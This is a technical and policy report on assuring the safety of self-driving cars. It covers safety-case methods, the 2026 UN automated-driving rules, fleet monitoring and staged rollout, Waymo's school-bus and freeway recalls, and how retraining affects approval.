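Engineers usually draw the argument as a tree, often in a format called Goal Structuring Notation. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, point out that the notation helps people lay out an argument but offers little guidance on whether the evidence is good enough. Some teams draw the tree only to document decisions they have already made, so a tidy diagram does not show that the argument informed those decisions.

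### Part of a case for a pedestrian detector

Suppose a car drives itself in towns, in daylight, at up to 50 km/h. Engineers at vehicle level have worked out that its detector may completely miss no more than one crossing pedestrian in 10,000. The part of the safety case about this limit might look like this, with invented figures.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | On the roads where the car may operate, the detector misses no more than one crossing pedestrian in 10,000 |
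| Strategy | Measure the miss rate on recorded encounters, and argue that the recordings resemble those roads |
| Evidence | 30,000 recorded encounters without a miss |
| Assumptions | The recordings are representative, the labels include every pedestrian, and nobody tuned the network on these recordings |
| Possible defeaters | The recordings include few wheelchair users; the labellers may have overlooked people whom the camera could not see |

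After n encounters without a miss, the team can say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 3/n, which here is one in 10,000.

An assessor might begin with the wheelchair users, who appear in only 60 of the 30,000 encounters. If the detector missed one wheelchair user in 20 and nobody else, its overall miss rate would be 60/30,000 × 1/20, or exactly one in 10,000. The claim would be true, although one small group would bear all the risk. The developer could add a separate claim about wheelchair users, but 60 encounters without a miss would only support a miss-rate limit of about one in 20. Supporting a limit of one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 encounters without a miss.

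The labels are a harder problem. If the labellers worked from the camera images, a pedestrian lost in glare is missing from both the detector's output and the labels, so the test does not count a miss. If this happens in one encounter in 5,000, the true miss rate is at least twice the limit. Collecting more recordings would not help, because the new labels would omit these pedestrians too.

The reviewer has found a weakness that the confidence calculation could not reveal. The developer could fit the test cars with lidar and have the labellers check its data too, but it would then need evidence that the lidar detects the people the camera misses. Or it could stop the car from driving itself towards a low sun, or accept the doubt as a residual risk and record who accepted it.

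### Deciding that an argument is complete

Each answer to a defeater tends to introduce a new claim with its own assumptions, so a safety case also needs a stopping point. ISO/PAS 8800 requires an assurance argument of this kind but leaves it to judgement whether the argument is sufficient. Three other approaches give more guidance.

UL 4600 is an American standard for evaluating autonomous products, which the safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories first published in 2020. It requires a safety case but sets no tolerable accident rate or list of tests to pass. It lists topics for the case to address, including sensors, machine learning, maintenance and interaction with people outside the car. Some topics are mandatory, but the developer may leave out others if it records an acceptable reason. An assessor independent of the development team then reviews the case.

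Under UL 4600, an argument is complete when it deals with every topic that applies and the assessor accepts it. The standard's lists of topics are useful because they can remind developers of things they overlooked, such as label quality. But the lists contain only what their writers thought of, and the assessor still has to recognise when a paragraph on a topic is weak.

AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, comes from the University of York, where Hawkins helped to develop it. It concentrates on the learned component and divides the work into six stages:

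1. define the component's role in the wider system;
2. set its safety requirements;
3. collect and check the data;
4. train the model;
5. verify the model;
6. integrate it into the system.

For each stage, AMLAS provides a template for part of the argument and a list of the documents the team needs. The team can move on once it has filled in the template and its evidence supports the claims. This prevents large omissions, such as a case with excellent test results and no account of the data, but it does not settle whether 60 wheelchair users are enough. Chen and colleagues add that producing and checking the evidence takes a lot of mostly manual work. They also note that AMLAS deals mainly with development and does not fully address systems that adapt in use.

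Assurance 2.0, which the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed, has the most demanding idea of completeness. Its users look for defeaters deliberately, and they may build an argument from only five kinds of step. In the pedestrian example, these would be:

- concretion, which turns "the detector is good enough" into a limit of one miss in 10,000;
- substitution, which replaces a claim about roads with a claim about recordings;
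- decomposition, which splits a claim into parts, such as dry and wet weather;
- calculation, which derives the 95% limit from 30,000 encounters;
- evidence incorporation, which connects a test report to the claim it supports.

Separating the steps lets an assessor see which ones need the closest scrutiny. In the example, the calculation is easy to check, but the problem with the labels is hidden in the substitution. To justify such a step, the developer adds a side claim, for instance that the labelled recordings include everyone who was on the road.

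The goal is "indefeasible confidence", which Chen and colleagues explain as a state in which no credible new information would overturn the judgement that the system is safe. Nobody can observe that state directly, because nobody knows what information is still to come. Assessors can at least check that every defeater raised so far has either been answered or had its risk accepted by a named person. They could also require fresh reviewers to search for more defeaters, and stop when the search finds nothing that would change the decision.

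Chen and colleagues also argue that Assurance 2.0 has no standard way to make sure that all the relevant arguments are present. They propose a template that covers requirements, testing and the period after release. Within each phase, the team works through six headings borrowed from factory quality control: people, machines, materials, methods, measurement and environment. One of the paper's authors works for Wayve, a British developer of AI driving software, so the template has at least some connection to industrial practice. But the stated aim of identifying "a complete set of safety arguments" is too ambitious, because a team can write something under all six headings and still miss a hazard such as glare.

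### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulators have already written the reviewed safety case into the UN rules for automated driving. The UN's vehicle forum, WP.29, adopted two versions of the rules on 24 June 2026, Global Technical Regulation No. 26 and UN Regulation No. 185. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that more than half of the 62 parties to the 1958 agreement voted on the UN Regulation and approved it unanimously, and that 13 countries, including the United States, China and Canada, voted separately to add the rules to a 1998 agreement.

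The two documents share their technical content but differ in legal force. A UN Regulation binds the countries that apply it, whereas a Global Technical Regulation is a template that each country must turn into its own law before using it, according to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a law-firm overview of the drafts.

Before release, the manufacturer must submit its safety management system to an audit of the policies, responsibilities and procedures it uses to control risk. It must also show that its test environments, especially its simulators, are credible. Its safety case must then show that the system matches a competent and careful human driver.

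A type-approval authority reviews the safety case under the UN Regulation, but under the global version the reviewer may be a designated assessor, depending on the country. Reviewers also audit the manufacturer's scenario analysis to see whether it covers reasonably foreseeable conditions, and they may run confirmatory tests.

A confirmatory test checks whether the manufacturer's simulator is accurate, whereas the braking tests in FMVSS 127 check whether the car avoids a collision. Suppose the simulator predicts that the car will stop 4 m short of a mannequin, and on the track it stops only 1 m short. The car has avoided the mannequin, but the authority has reason to doubt every other result from that simulator. A single test can therefore weaken a large part of the argument. Agreement in a few tests supports the argument less strongly, because the simulator may still be wrong in situations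 that nobody has compared with reality.

The rules rely less on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", in the words of the session report on GlobalAutoRegs, so they leave a lot to the reviewer. One example is the comparison with a careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed official guidance under which manufacturers would explain how they apply that comparison. They could use a model of a reference driver, as Regulation 157 does for cut-ins, or judge the system's behaviour in other ways, and no approach would be presumed better. Two manufacturers could therefore compare their cars with different drivers, and the authority would have to decide whether each choice was reasonable.

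### When Regulation 185 takes effect

Reports differ on when the rules begin to apply. UN News wrote in June that this would take roughly one month, while the secretary of the working party that drafted them told the news agency AFP to expect January 2027. The United Nations notice of 30 July 2026 settles the question for Regulation 185, whose objection period ends on about 30 January 2027. The regulation should enter into force then. Stopping it would take objections from 13 of the 62 parties, which seems unlikely after a unanimous vote.

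The global version has no comparable date. As NHTSA explains, each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start its own process for adopting all or part of that version. A country that cannot do so tells WP.29 why.

Authorities may have to begin work before the guidance is agreed. The interpretation document is still a draft, and WP.29 will not vote on it until March 2027 at the earliest, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). The document will explain the requirements without adding to them.

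Regulation 185 itself also needs correcting. In September 2026, Britain submitted a paper, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, that lists requirements in the regulation with no assessment provision and assessment provisions that correspond to no requirement. An authority could therefore complete every assessment in the regulation without examining everything the manufacturer had to do. Experts have until January 2029 to deliver proposals for the next phase of the rules.

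### Confirmation bias

People who write a safety case usually want the system to be approved, so they notice evidence in its favour more readily than evidence against it. Chen and colleagues list confirmation bias among the problems that remain in Assurance 2.0, even though its users are supposed to search for defeaters.

The best-known warning about poorly checked safety cases is the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006 after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently prepared a safety case for the aircraft. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an independent review for the government, reported in 2009 that those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for decades. The safety case left many hazards open or unclassified. QinetiQ, the company meant to act as independent adviser,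 signed off the work without properly checking it.

One accident shows that hiring an outside firm is not enough if the firm does not read the safety argument or shares the developer's belief that the answer is already known. We cannot estimate from a single case how often assessors miss serious flaws.

Audits of safety management can weaken in a less obvious way, by checking whether measures exist rather than whether they work. One proposal for the UN guidance would change a passage about "effective communication channels" to refer only to the existence of such channels. Another would replace an expectation that companies actively develop staff competence with a focus on whether training plans exist and are maintained. Existence is much easier to check consistently, but a company can have a hotline for safety concerns that nobody dares to use.

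### Assessors who disagree

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents American carmakers, objected to NHTSA that rules about a company's processes depend on the judgement of the people who apply them, and that "third-party review does not resolve this subjectivity". It also complained that the UN draft does not define "sufficient" validation, which could leave manufacturers with an open-ended duty to test. It added that outside testers may lack the technical capacity to assess an automated car across the full range of real traffic.

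The Alliance would benefit from lighter obligations, and it challenged FMVSS 127 in court, which has very clear thresholds. But it supported adopting the global rules, and its complaint about the word "sufficient" is fair. One competent assessor could accept 60 encounters with wheelchair users and another could demand 3,000 without either misreading the regulation.

Mutual recognition makes this more serious, because a manufacturer needs approval from only one authority. Suppose each of ten authorities had a 10% chance of accepting a particular case with a serious flaw. If they judged independently, the chance that at least one would accept it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A manufacturer that could keep applying until one accepted would face a much weaker check than any single authority provides. Authorities could reduce this danger by telling one another which cases they refused and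 why.

A safety case is also harder to make for an end-to-end system, in which a single AI model performs the whole driving task, because there may be no separate pedestrian detector to make claims about. Japan raised this with the UN experts in October 2026, pointing out that it is hard to see how such a model reaches a decision, to reproduce its behaviour and to find causes after an accident. It proposed identifying the issues before considering new requirements. Until then, developers can still make claims about how the whole car behaves, but assessors lose many of the intermediate steps where they could have found a mistake.

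### Safety cases without a reviewer

Consumer Reports warned that if NHTSA simply added a safety case to the American system of self-certification, the documents could become "unreviewed self-attestations". The manufacturer would write the argument, judge it sufficient and release the car, and nobody outside the company would have to approve the argument.

This criticism applies to safety cases without review, and advocates of the approach would largely agree with it. Consumer Reports suggests that NHTSA could evaluate the cases itself or require independent experts to verify and validate the system. Either would take time and money, and NHTSA would need staff who understand machine learning well enough to challenge a manufacturer's specialists.

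The agency has not gone that far. In July 2026, it asked for comments on an update of its voluntary guidance for automated driving, which may include a chapter on safety cases. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Such guidance could improve the arguments companies write, but it could not require them to let anyone else judge those arguments.

### Making review more reliable

A second reviewer helps most when working separately from the first. If each has a 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, there is an 84% chance that at least one of two independent reviewers will find it. The gain is smaller when both have the same training and start from the developer's diagram of the safety argument. It would be better for one of them to start from the raw data or a fresh list of hazards and look at the developer's argument only later.

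Two separate reviews also give a rough estimate of how many flaws remain undiscovered. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 flaws and the other finds 10, with six in common. The second reviewer has found half of the flaws the first found, and so may have found about half of all the flaws, which suggests a total of 20. Together they have found 16, so about four remain. Software engineers have used this method when inspecting code. The estimate is usually too low if some flaws are much harder to find than others, because both reviewers tend to miss the hard ones.

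Regulators could measure assessors' reliability more directly by planting known errors in copies of a safety case and giving the copies to several assessors. The share of errors each one found would show how well the assessors detected errors and how much they differed. Regulators could then require firms to reach a minimum detection rate before judging real cases.

Advocates also want disagreements to stay on record. If an assessor rejects the developer's answer about glare, the objection should remain in the safety case, with the name of whoever decided to go ahead. The person approving release then knows about the dispute, and investigators can find it after an accident. Assurance 2.0 allows for this by having its users either answer a defeater or explicitly accept it as a residual risk. People can still ignore a recorded objection, but doing so is riskier for them.

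Measures of confidence might help assessors weigh a long argument by showing how much doubt can build up over many plausible steps. If a conclusion needs ten claims to be true and the team is 95% confident in each, the ten 5% doubts could add up, so confidence in the conclusion might be only 50%. If the doubts were independent, it would still be only about 60%.

But most of the ten figures would be somebody's opinion. A team can calculate a confidence level for 30,000 encounters, but not for the claim that the recordings resemble the roads. In 2017, Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA reviewed the proposed methods for calculating confidence in such arguments and showed that the methods can produce implausible results. They concluded that the methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to approve a critical system.

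Authorities may become more consistent just by comparing decisions. A UN workshop on applying the new rules first met on 15 October 2026 and is mandated to exchange interpretations and good practice until November 2028. If authorities share how much evidence they accepted for wheelchair users or for driving in glare, later applicants will have figures to aim for that Regulation 185 does not supply.

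## The case for treating release as the start of assurance

A car model can pass its tests, meet its statistical target and satisfy its assessors before many of the cars have driven in traffic. Advocates of the fourth approach therefore treat the risk estimate at release as a hypothesis and expect part of it to be wrong. They want the manufacturer to start with so few cars that an error does little harm, and to collect data that reveal the error quickly. Somebody must also have the authority to restrict the function or switch it off.

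BMW's release estimate is unusually detailed, but Werling and colleagues warn that it could leave out risks. Engineers may have overlooked a hazardous scenario, roads may differ from their assumptions, and the mix of scenarios may shift over the years. More testing before release can reduce the first two problems, but it can do little about changes in traffic after release.

ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 already require field monitoring. The fourth approach also makes the decision to keep cars on the road, or add more, depend on the results.

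### Turning assumptions into indicators

Many assumptions in a safety case can be checked on the road. UL 4600, the American standard for safety cases, uses the term safety performance indicator (SPI) for a measurement that checks them. Each SPI is tied to a particular claim and has a threshold. If the measurement crosses it, the claim is in doubt, even if nobody has been hurt.

The pedestrian detector in the earlier safety case might have indicators like these, with invented thresholds.

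| Assumption in the safety case | Measurement on the road | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| The detector misses at most one crossing pedestrian in 10,000 | Pedestrians whom the lidar detects and the camera misses | More than one in 10,000 |
| Two pedestrians in 1,000 use a wheelchair | Wheelchair users among detected pedestrians | More than three in 1,000 |
| The car never drives itself towards a low sun | Automated driving towards a low sun | Any |
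| Drivers behind can cope when the car brakes hard | Near misses from behind after automated braking | More than one per 100,000 km |

When a measurement looks wrong, the cars send recordings of the seconds around each event, and analysts look for the cause. The manufacturer can restrict the operational design domain, update the system or stop operation. A restriction is often the quickest response, because engineers can impose it before they fully understand the problem.

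In spring 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, responded to a fault in cars already in service. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and the agency's acknowledgement of the recall describe how the cars could slow down for a flooded lane on a higher-speed road but then drive into the water. Waymo tightened its weather limits and changed its maps. According to NHTSA, every affected car had these interim measures by 20 April, while the permanent remedy was still in development.

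The first indicator in the table has a weakness, since a car cannot report a pedestrian whom none of its sensors detected. Engineers can partly get around this by searching backwards through recordings. If the detector first reports a woman 15 m away, and earlier images show her in plain view at 50 m, they have found a late detection. But if no sensor ever detects her, they have no starting point for the search unless the car hits her or somebody outside the company reports the incident.

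### How soon a fleet reveals an error

Suppose a fleet drives 400,000 automated km a day. Waymo's fleet was about that size in October 2025, when it covered roughly two million miles a week, or 460,000 km a day, according to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). The average wait for an event is

days = 1 / (events per km × km per day)

An event with a rate of one per million km therefore occurs every 2.5 days on average, and one with a rate of one per 100 million km every 250 days. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one event, the manufacturer has to wait three times as long, or about a week for the common event and just over two years for the rare one.

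A single event may be only weak statistical evidence that a safety case is wrong. Suppose the safety case claimed at most one death per billion km, and the first death comes after 250 days, when the fleet has driven 100 million km. A fleet with a rate of exactly one death per billion km would have about a 10% chance of causing a death in that distance. The death is still a good reason to investigate.

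Common events give a much clearer signal. If an event occurs once per million km, the fleet will average 12 in 30 days. If the manufacturer sets the alarm to go off at 19 events, chance alone will trigger it in about 4% of such periods. If the true rate doubles, the alarm will have an 87% chance of going off in a given period. Lowering the threshold would catch more real problems but also cause more false alarms.

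In a larger fleet, errors appear in fewer days but after the same number of kilometres, and the fleet does more damage while the manufacturer responds. If analysts need 14 days to find the cause and restrict the function, the fleet in the example has on average 5.6 further events of the common kind during that time, and a fleet ten times as large has 56. This is the strongest practical argument for keeping a new system's fleet small until the manufacturer knows it can respond quickly.

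In BMW's framework, Werling and colleagues describe a dedicated team that analyses every minimal-risk manoeuvre in the customer fleet around the clock. This manoeuvre is the controlled stop that an automated car makes when it can't continue safely and the driver doesn't take over. If manoeuvres unexpectedly cluster in a region or on a stretch of road, the function is shut down there immediately according to set criteria. Drivers then have to drive there themselves, which is less convenient but leaves nobody stranded.

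The paper gives no values for these criteria, and choosing them is hard because the team watches many places at once. Suppose it monitors 1,000 stretches of motorway and expects two manoeuvres a week on each. With a weekly limit of eight, a given stretch would reach the limit by chance only about once in 900 weeks, but the 1,000 stretches together would cause about one needless shutdown a week. Raising the limit to ten would reduce this to about one every five months, but a real problem would have to produce more manoeuvres before anyone acted.

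### Monitors and fallback inside the car

Fleet data take days to analyse, but a runtime monitor in a single car checks the network's output several times a second so that the car can react before a collision.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, generate such monitors from rules in a formal language called signal temporal logic. One of their examples is

G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0, 0.1] (conf > 0.8))

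G means "always" and F means "at some moment within the interval". So whenever an object that the network classifies as a pedestrian is less than 30 m away, the network's confidence must exceed 0.8 within a tenth of a second.

A similar rule was tested in simulation on a pedestrian detector. The detector's confidence had to stay above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the pedestrian was within 30 m. The detector broke the rule in 31 of 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden people, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures. In one, the car turned into a low sun and the detector lost a pedestrian for 12 frames. The monitor raised the alarm because a person it had been tracking nearby had disappeared without leaving the area.

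In the two failures the monitor missed, the network classified the pedestrian with high confidence as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang suggest a new rule that no real pedestrian may be classified as a statue. But a monitor on the road would need another sensor or network to detect whether a pedestrian is real. Engineers can prove that a monitor enforces its rule, but the rule can only refer to signals the car has, so Yang and Wang's aim of "provable safety" is too ambitious for perception.

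The monitor raised no false alarms in 100 ordinary scenarios, which gives a 95% confidence interval of zero to 3.6% for the false-alarm rate per scenario. At the top of that range, a car that meets 50 such scenarios a day would average almost two false alarms daily, so a manufacturer would need a far longer test before letting the monitor control the brakes.

After an alarm, the car needs a fallback. Yang and Wang describe stopping, switching to a simpler backup controller, or continuing at a lower speed with more distance to other vehicles. The right choice depends on the road, since stopping is sensible in a quiet street but may be dangerous in a motorway lane.

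### Expanding in stages

In a staged deployment, a manufacturer might begin with 50 cars in one district in daylight, then add cars, night driving and more districts as experience accumulates. The intuition is that a car that has driven safely so far will probably also manage the next, similar stretch. In *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2021), Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini proved theorems about how much confidence in that next stretch a safe record can justify if the analyst avoids optimistic assumptions.

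A simplified version of the reasoning goes as follows. Before release, assessors are 90% sure that the car's rate of serious accidents is practically zero. In the other 10% of cases it has some unknown rate λ. The car then drives t km without an accident. The probability of an accident in the next T km is

0.1 × e^(−λt) × (1 − e^(−λT)) / (0.9 + 0.1 × e^(−λt))

As in conservative Bayesian inference, the analyst assumes the worst case, here the value of λ that makes this probability largest. That value is intermediate, because with a very high λ the car would almost certainly have had an accident already, and with a very low λ it is unlikely to have one over the next stretch. The resulting probability depends only on how long the next stretch is compared with the past.

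| Next stretch compared with all past driving | Highest probability of an accident in it |
|---|---|
| No past driving | 10% |
| Ten times as long | 7.3% |
| Equally long | 2.6% |
| A tenth as long | 0.4% |

The table supports expansion in proportion to experience. A manufacturer that doubles its total distance at each stage accepts a risk of up to 2.6% per stage. One that adds a tenth each time keeps the risk below 0.4%, but needs about 24 stages to multiply its total distance by ten. Both figures can be used to decide whether to allow the next stage, but neither is low enough to show that the car is safer than a human over its lifetime.

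Like a distance target, the calculation holds only if the driving conditions and the software stay the same. The initial 90% confidence also needs evidence, so staged deployment still requires tests and a safety case before the first stage. If assessors were only 50% sure, the risk over the next stretch of equal length would be up to 17%.

### What companies have to report

Regulators can check field monitoring only if they receive its results. In the United States, NHTSA relies on a 2021 standing order, since amended, that requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes. According to NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), the current version applies if the automation was active at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

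| | Driver assistance, level 2 | Automated driving, levels 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Within five days of learning of the crash | A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, plus any crash after which a vehicle needs towing |
| By the 15th of the following month | Only updates to earlier reports | Updates, and certain less serious crashes with property damage |

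The agency expects about 3,700 reports a year on crashes involving level 2 systems and 5,400 on crashes involving automated driving systems. The order has limited value as an early warning because it covers only crashes. It does not require a company to report that a car ran a red light and hit nobody.

The UN rules are broader in scope. The January 2026 draft required manufacturers to report critical and significant occurrences, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems*. The draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) adds reporting templates and thresholds for deciding which occurrences are critical.

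Older UN rules are moving in the same direction. An April 2026 proposal for Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, would have manufacturers report critical incidents to the authority that approved the car. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), that authority would have at most 14 days to enter the report in a secure database for exchange with other authorities. This would help with the problem of mutual recognition, because a country that accepted another's approval could also learn of the car's failures.

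A report does not oblige the manufacturer to change anything. The European Commission and its research centre proposed guidance in May 2026 under which manufacturers would analyse every occurrence, but could close a case without carrying out every corrective action they had identified. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the reasoning behind the proposal is that the decision should weigh the consequences of the occurrence against the impact of a change. This is reasonable because a hasty fix can create a new hazard, but it again leaves the acceptable level of risk to judgement.

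### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm extended, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly stopped for such buses and then drove on too early.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) gives Waymo's account of the problem. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how they predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the bus's way and moved off to clear the path. The problem appeared only when the feature and the new predictions were combined, and neither was obviously dangerous by itself.

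Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September. Field monitoring identified the first known event, which occurred on 22 September. In October, engineers noticed that cars were passing stopped buses more often, and found the cause. A safety committee decided on 30 October to send out an urgent fix, which reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked the behaviour to no collisions and to 12 citations, all from 25 September to 14 November.

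At two million miles a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is roughly one per 2 million km. A fleet of that size should see such an event every four or five days, so it should detect the problem early. The full response took much longer, and the rollout ended 56 days after the first known event.

People outside the company detected the problem too. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report that a car in Atlanta had driven around a stopped bus near children who were getting off. The crash-reporting order had not required a report because there was no crash. In Austin, the school district counted 19 violations and asked Waymo to stop driving at times when pupils were getting on and off buses. On 24 November, NHTSA asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

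The district said that Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*. Waymo detected the problem quickly and had a fix, but did not use the restriction that would have protected pupils while the fix was unproven. Pausing for a few hours on school days would have cost the company some fares, but it would not have required knowing the cause.

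There were early signs that the fix was incomplete. Five of the 19 Austin incidents happened after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, as Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reported. Some of those cars may not have had the update yet, because the rollout continued until 17 November. But another incident happened on 1 December, after the rollout had ended. Waymo decided the next day to recall 3,067 vehicles, and filed the recall on 10 December. The recall involved no further change to the cars, which already had the updated software.

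An incident on 12 January 2026 had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigator, describes a Waymo car that stopped correctly for a bus in Austin. The car then sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus during that stop.

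The software fix changed how the car weighed blocking a bus against staying put, so it could not prevent a person from giving a wrong answer. An indicator that counts every illegal pass includes failures from both causes, while a test of the corrected software alone would have caught only those caused by the software. This is a good reason to define indicators by what the whole vehicle does.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy had been adequate for 2,895 Waymo vehicles. *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most of the known incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the update. The period after the update was about six times as long as the period between the faulty release and the fix, which makes the comparison less damning. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre,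 2026) reports that Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March 2026. Both statements can be true if the later incidents came mostly in the winter, or if some of them never led to a citation.

To tell how well each change worked, one would need the share of encounters with stopped school buses in which a car passed illegally, both before and after the change. Waymo's recall report does not give the number of encounters. The fix may have reduced illegal passes considerably, but the public record shows only that it did not end them.

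### Who bears the risk, and who sees the data

Critics object that this approach makes the public part of an experiment. A passenger chooses to enter a driverless taxi, but a child getting off a bus nearby has not agreed to help the manufacturer find software errors. Advocates can reply that every new car exposes people to some unknown risk, and that a small, closely watched fleet exposes fewer people. This reply is convincing only if there was already good evidence at release that the car was safe, and if the manufacturer restricts it at the first serious sign of trouble, because otherwise monitoring becomes an excuse for releasing a car too early.

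A harder objection to answer is that monitoring detects rare harms late. A defect that causes one death per 100 million km will usually remain hidden for months in the example fleet, and counting near misses helps only if they occur before the deaths. When a defect gives no such warning, monitoring can limit later deaths but does little to prevent the first, so it cannot replace the search for hazards before release.

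Manufacturers also control most of the data. They decide which events their cars record, how analysts classify them and, within the reporting rules, what outsiders learn. The Austin case became public partly because the district's buses carried cameras, and a district without them might have recorded nothing. Regulators could reduce the dependence on manufacturers by requiring them to publish the number of encounters as well as failures, and by letting independent analysts examine samples of the raw recordings.

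Someone outside the company also needs the power to act on the data. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) records that Waymo filed a recall in July 2026 because its cars could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. In November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's taxis from state freeways. It said that three of them had separately driven into restricted construction zones, and called the taxis an "imminent hazard to public safety" (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*). Days later, Waymo filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for manual traffic control such as police hand signals. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles.

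The freeway ban took effect while the software remedy for closed lanes was still in development. Every software update can also introduce a new fault, a risk that a ban avoids. Waymo's school-bus problem began with an update, after the fleet had already driven 100 million miles.

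## Whether safety evidence survives retraining and in-field learning

Field monitoring makes a car safer only if the manufacturer changes something in response. But test results, trouble-free kilometres and expert reviews all describe a particular version of the software. When engineers retrain a pedestrian detector because it misses wheelchair users, they produce a new network that has not yet been used on the road. A manufacturer that frequently corrects its cars therefore has less evidence about the version on the road than one that never changes them.

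Some safety evidence still counts after retraining, because the brakes and camera are the same and a retrained network usually behaves much like its predecessor. But release decisions depend on rare events, so small changes in behaviour matter. If a detector misses one pedestrian in 10,000, a new version that treats 99.9% of pedestrians exactly as the old one did could still miss up to eleven times as many.

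### Fleet retraining and on-vehicle learning

In fleet retraining, cars send recordings to the manufacturer, where staff label them. Developers then train a new version, test it and send it out as an update, so every car has the same network. In on-vehicle learning, the network changes its own parameters while the car is in use, so two cars that left the factory identical may behave differently a week later.

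Carmakers use fleet retraining for regulated safety functions. According to a document on AI in automotive safety systems, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, these systems do not train incrementally in the field. Retraining produces a new version, which must go through verification, validation and assessment again before the manufacturer distributes it.

Before May 2021, an expert told the UN working party on automated vehicles that learning in individual vehicles, rather than across the whole fleet, was an open regulatory issue, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In September 2022, the carmakers' international association, OICA, supported the working party's view that a new version of AI software is subject to approval if the software is relevant to a type approval (GlobalAutoRegs, *Views on Artificial Intelligence*, 2022). That view is hard to reconcile with learning in the vehicle, because the network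 creates a new version whenever it learns something.

### From retraining to redeployment

Clause 14.8 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers the response to field problems. Its first two parts deal with evaluating the risk and choosing countermeasures. Clause 14.8.3 covers retraining, revalidation, reapproval and redeployment, in that order.

To fix the wheelchair problem, developers would add recordings of wheelchair users to the training data and retrain the network. They would check the new version against all its safety requirements, including those the old version already met. Someone with the authority to accept the remaining risk would have to do so before the cars received the update. A manufacturer rushing to correct a dangerous fault has a strong reason to shorten the revalidation.

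Clause 14.5 covers "continual, periodic re-evaluation of the assurance argument". Re-evaluation makes sense even without retraining, because the argument can become wrong while the car stays the same. If a city fills up with electric scooters, recordings made before they arrived no longer represent its streets. After retraining, the team also has to decide whether each piece of evidence in the argument still describes the car.

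Few companies seem to have made this routine. *Safe AI Compliance in CI/CD for Software-Defined Vehicles*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology (Daneshvar-Minabi and Heijkenskjöld, 2026), analysed twelve interviews with industry professionals and researchers. Some interviewees knew ISO/PAS 8800, but formal company procedures for conforming to it were largely absent.

The thesis describes a conflict between continuous delivery, in which developers build, test and release small changes automatically, and compliance checks, which companies often leave until development is finished. For a learned component, a failure found that late can mean collecting new data, retraining the network and verifying it again, which takes far more time than rewriting code. Twelve interviews cannot show how common the problem is, but it is plausible for any company that updates its cars several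 times a year.

### When an update needs a new approval

ISO/PAS 8800 is voluntary, but UN Regulation 156 on software updates, in force since January 2021, binds the countries that apply it. Its Spanish edition, UNECE's *Reglamento n.o 156 de las Naciones Unidas* (2021), sets out a two-stage check.

An approval authority first assesses the manufacturer's system for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. For every update, the manufacturer must then work out and record, among other things:

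- whether the update affects an approved system or any parameter used to approve it;
- whether it adds, changes or enables a function compared with the approved vehicle;
- which other systems depend on the updated one;
- whether the earlier test results still cover the vehicle.

The manufacturer must also confirm that the update has passed verification and validation. If a change to approved software leads to a new approval or an extension of the old one, the software gets a new identification number. A presentation by Zastrow (2021), of the carmaker Stellantis, shows that a car can have a separate number for each regulation its software has to satisfy. An update to the headlight software therefore need not change the number for automated lane keeping.

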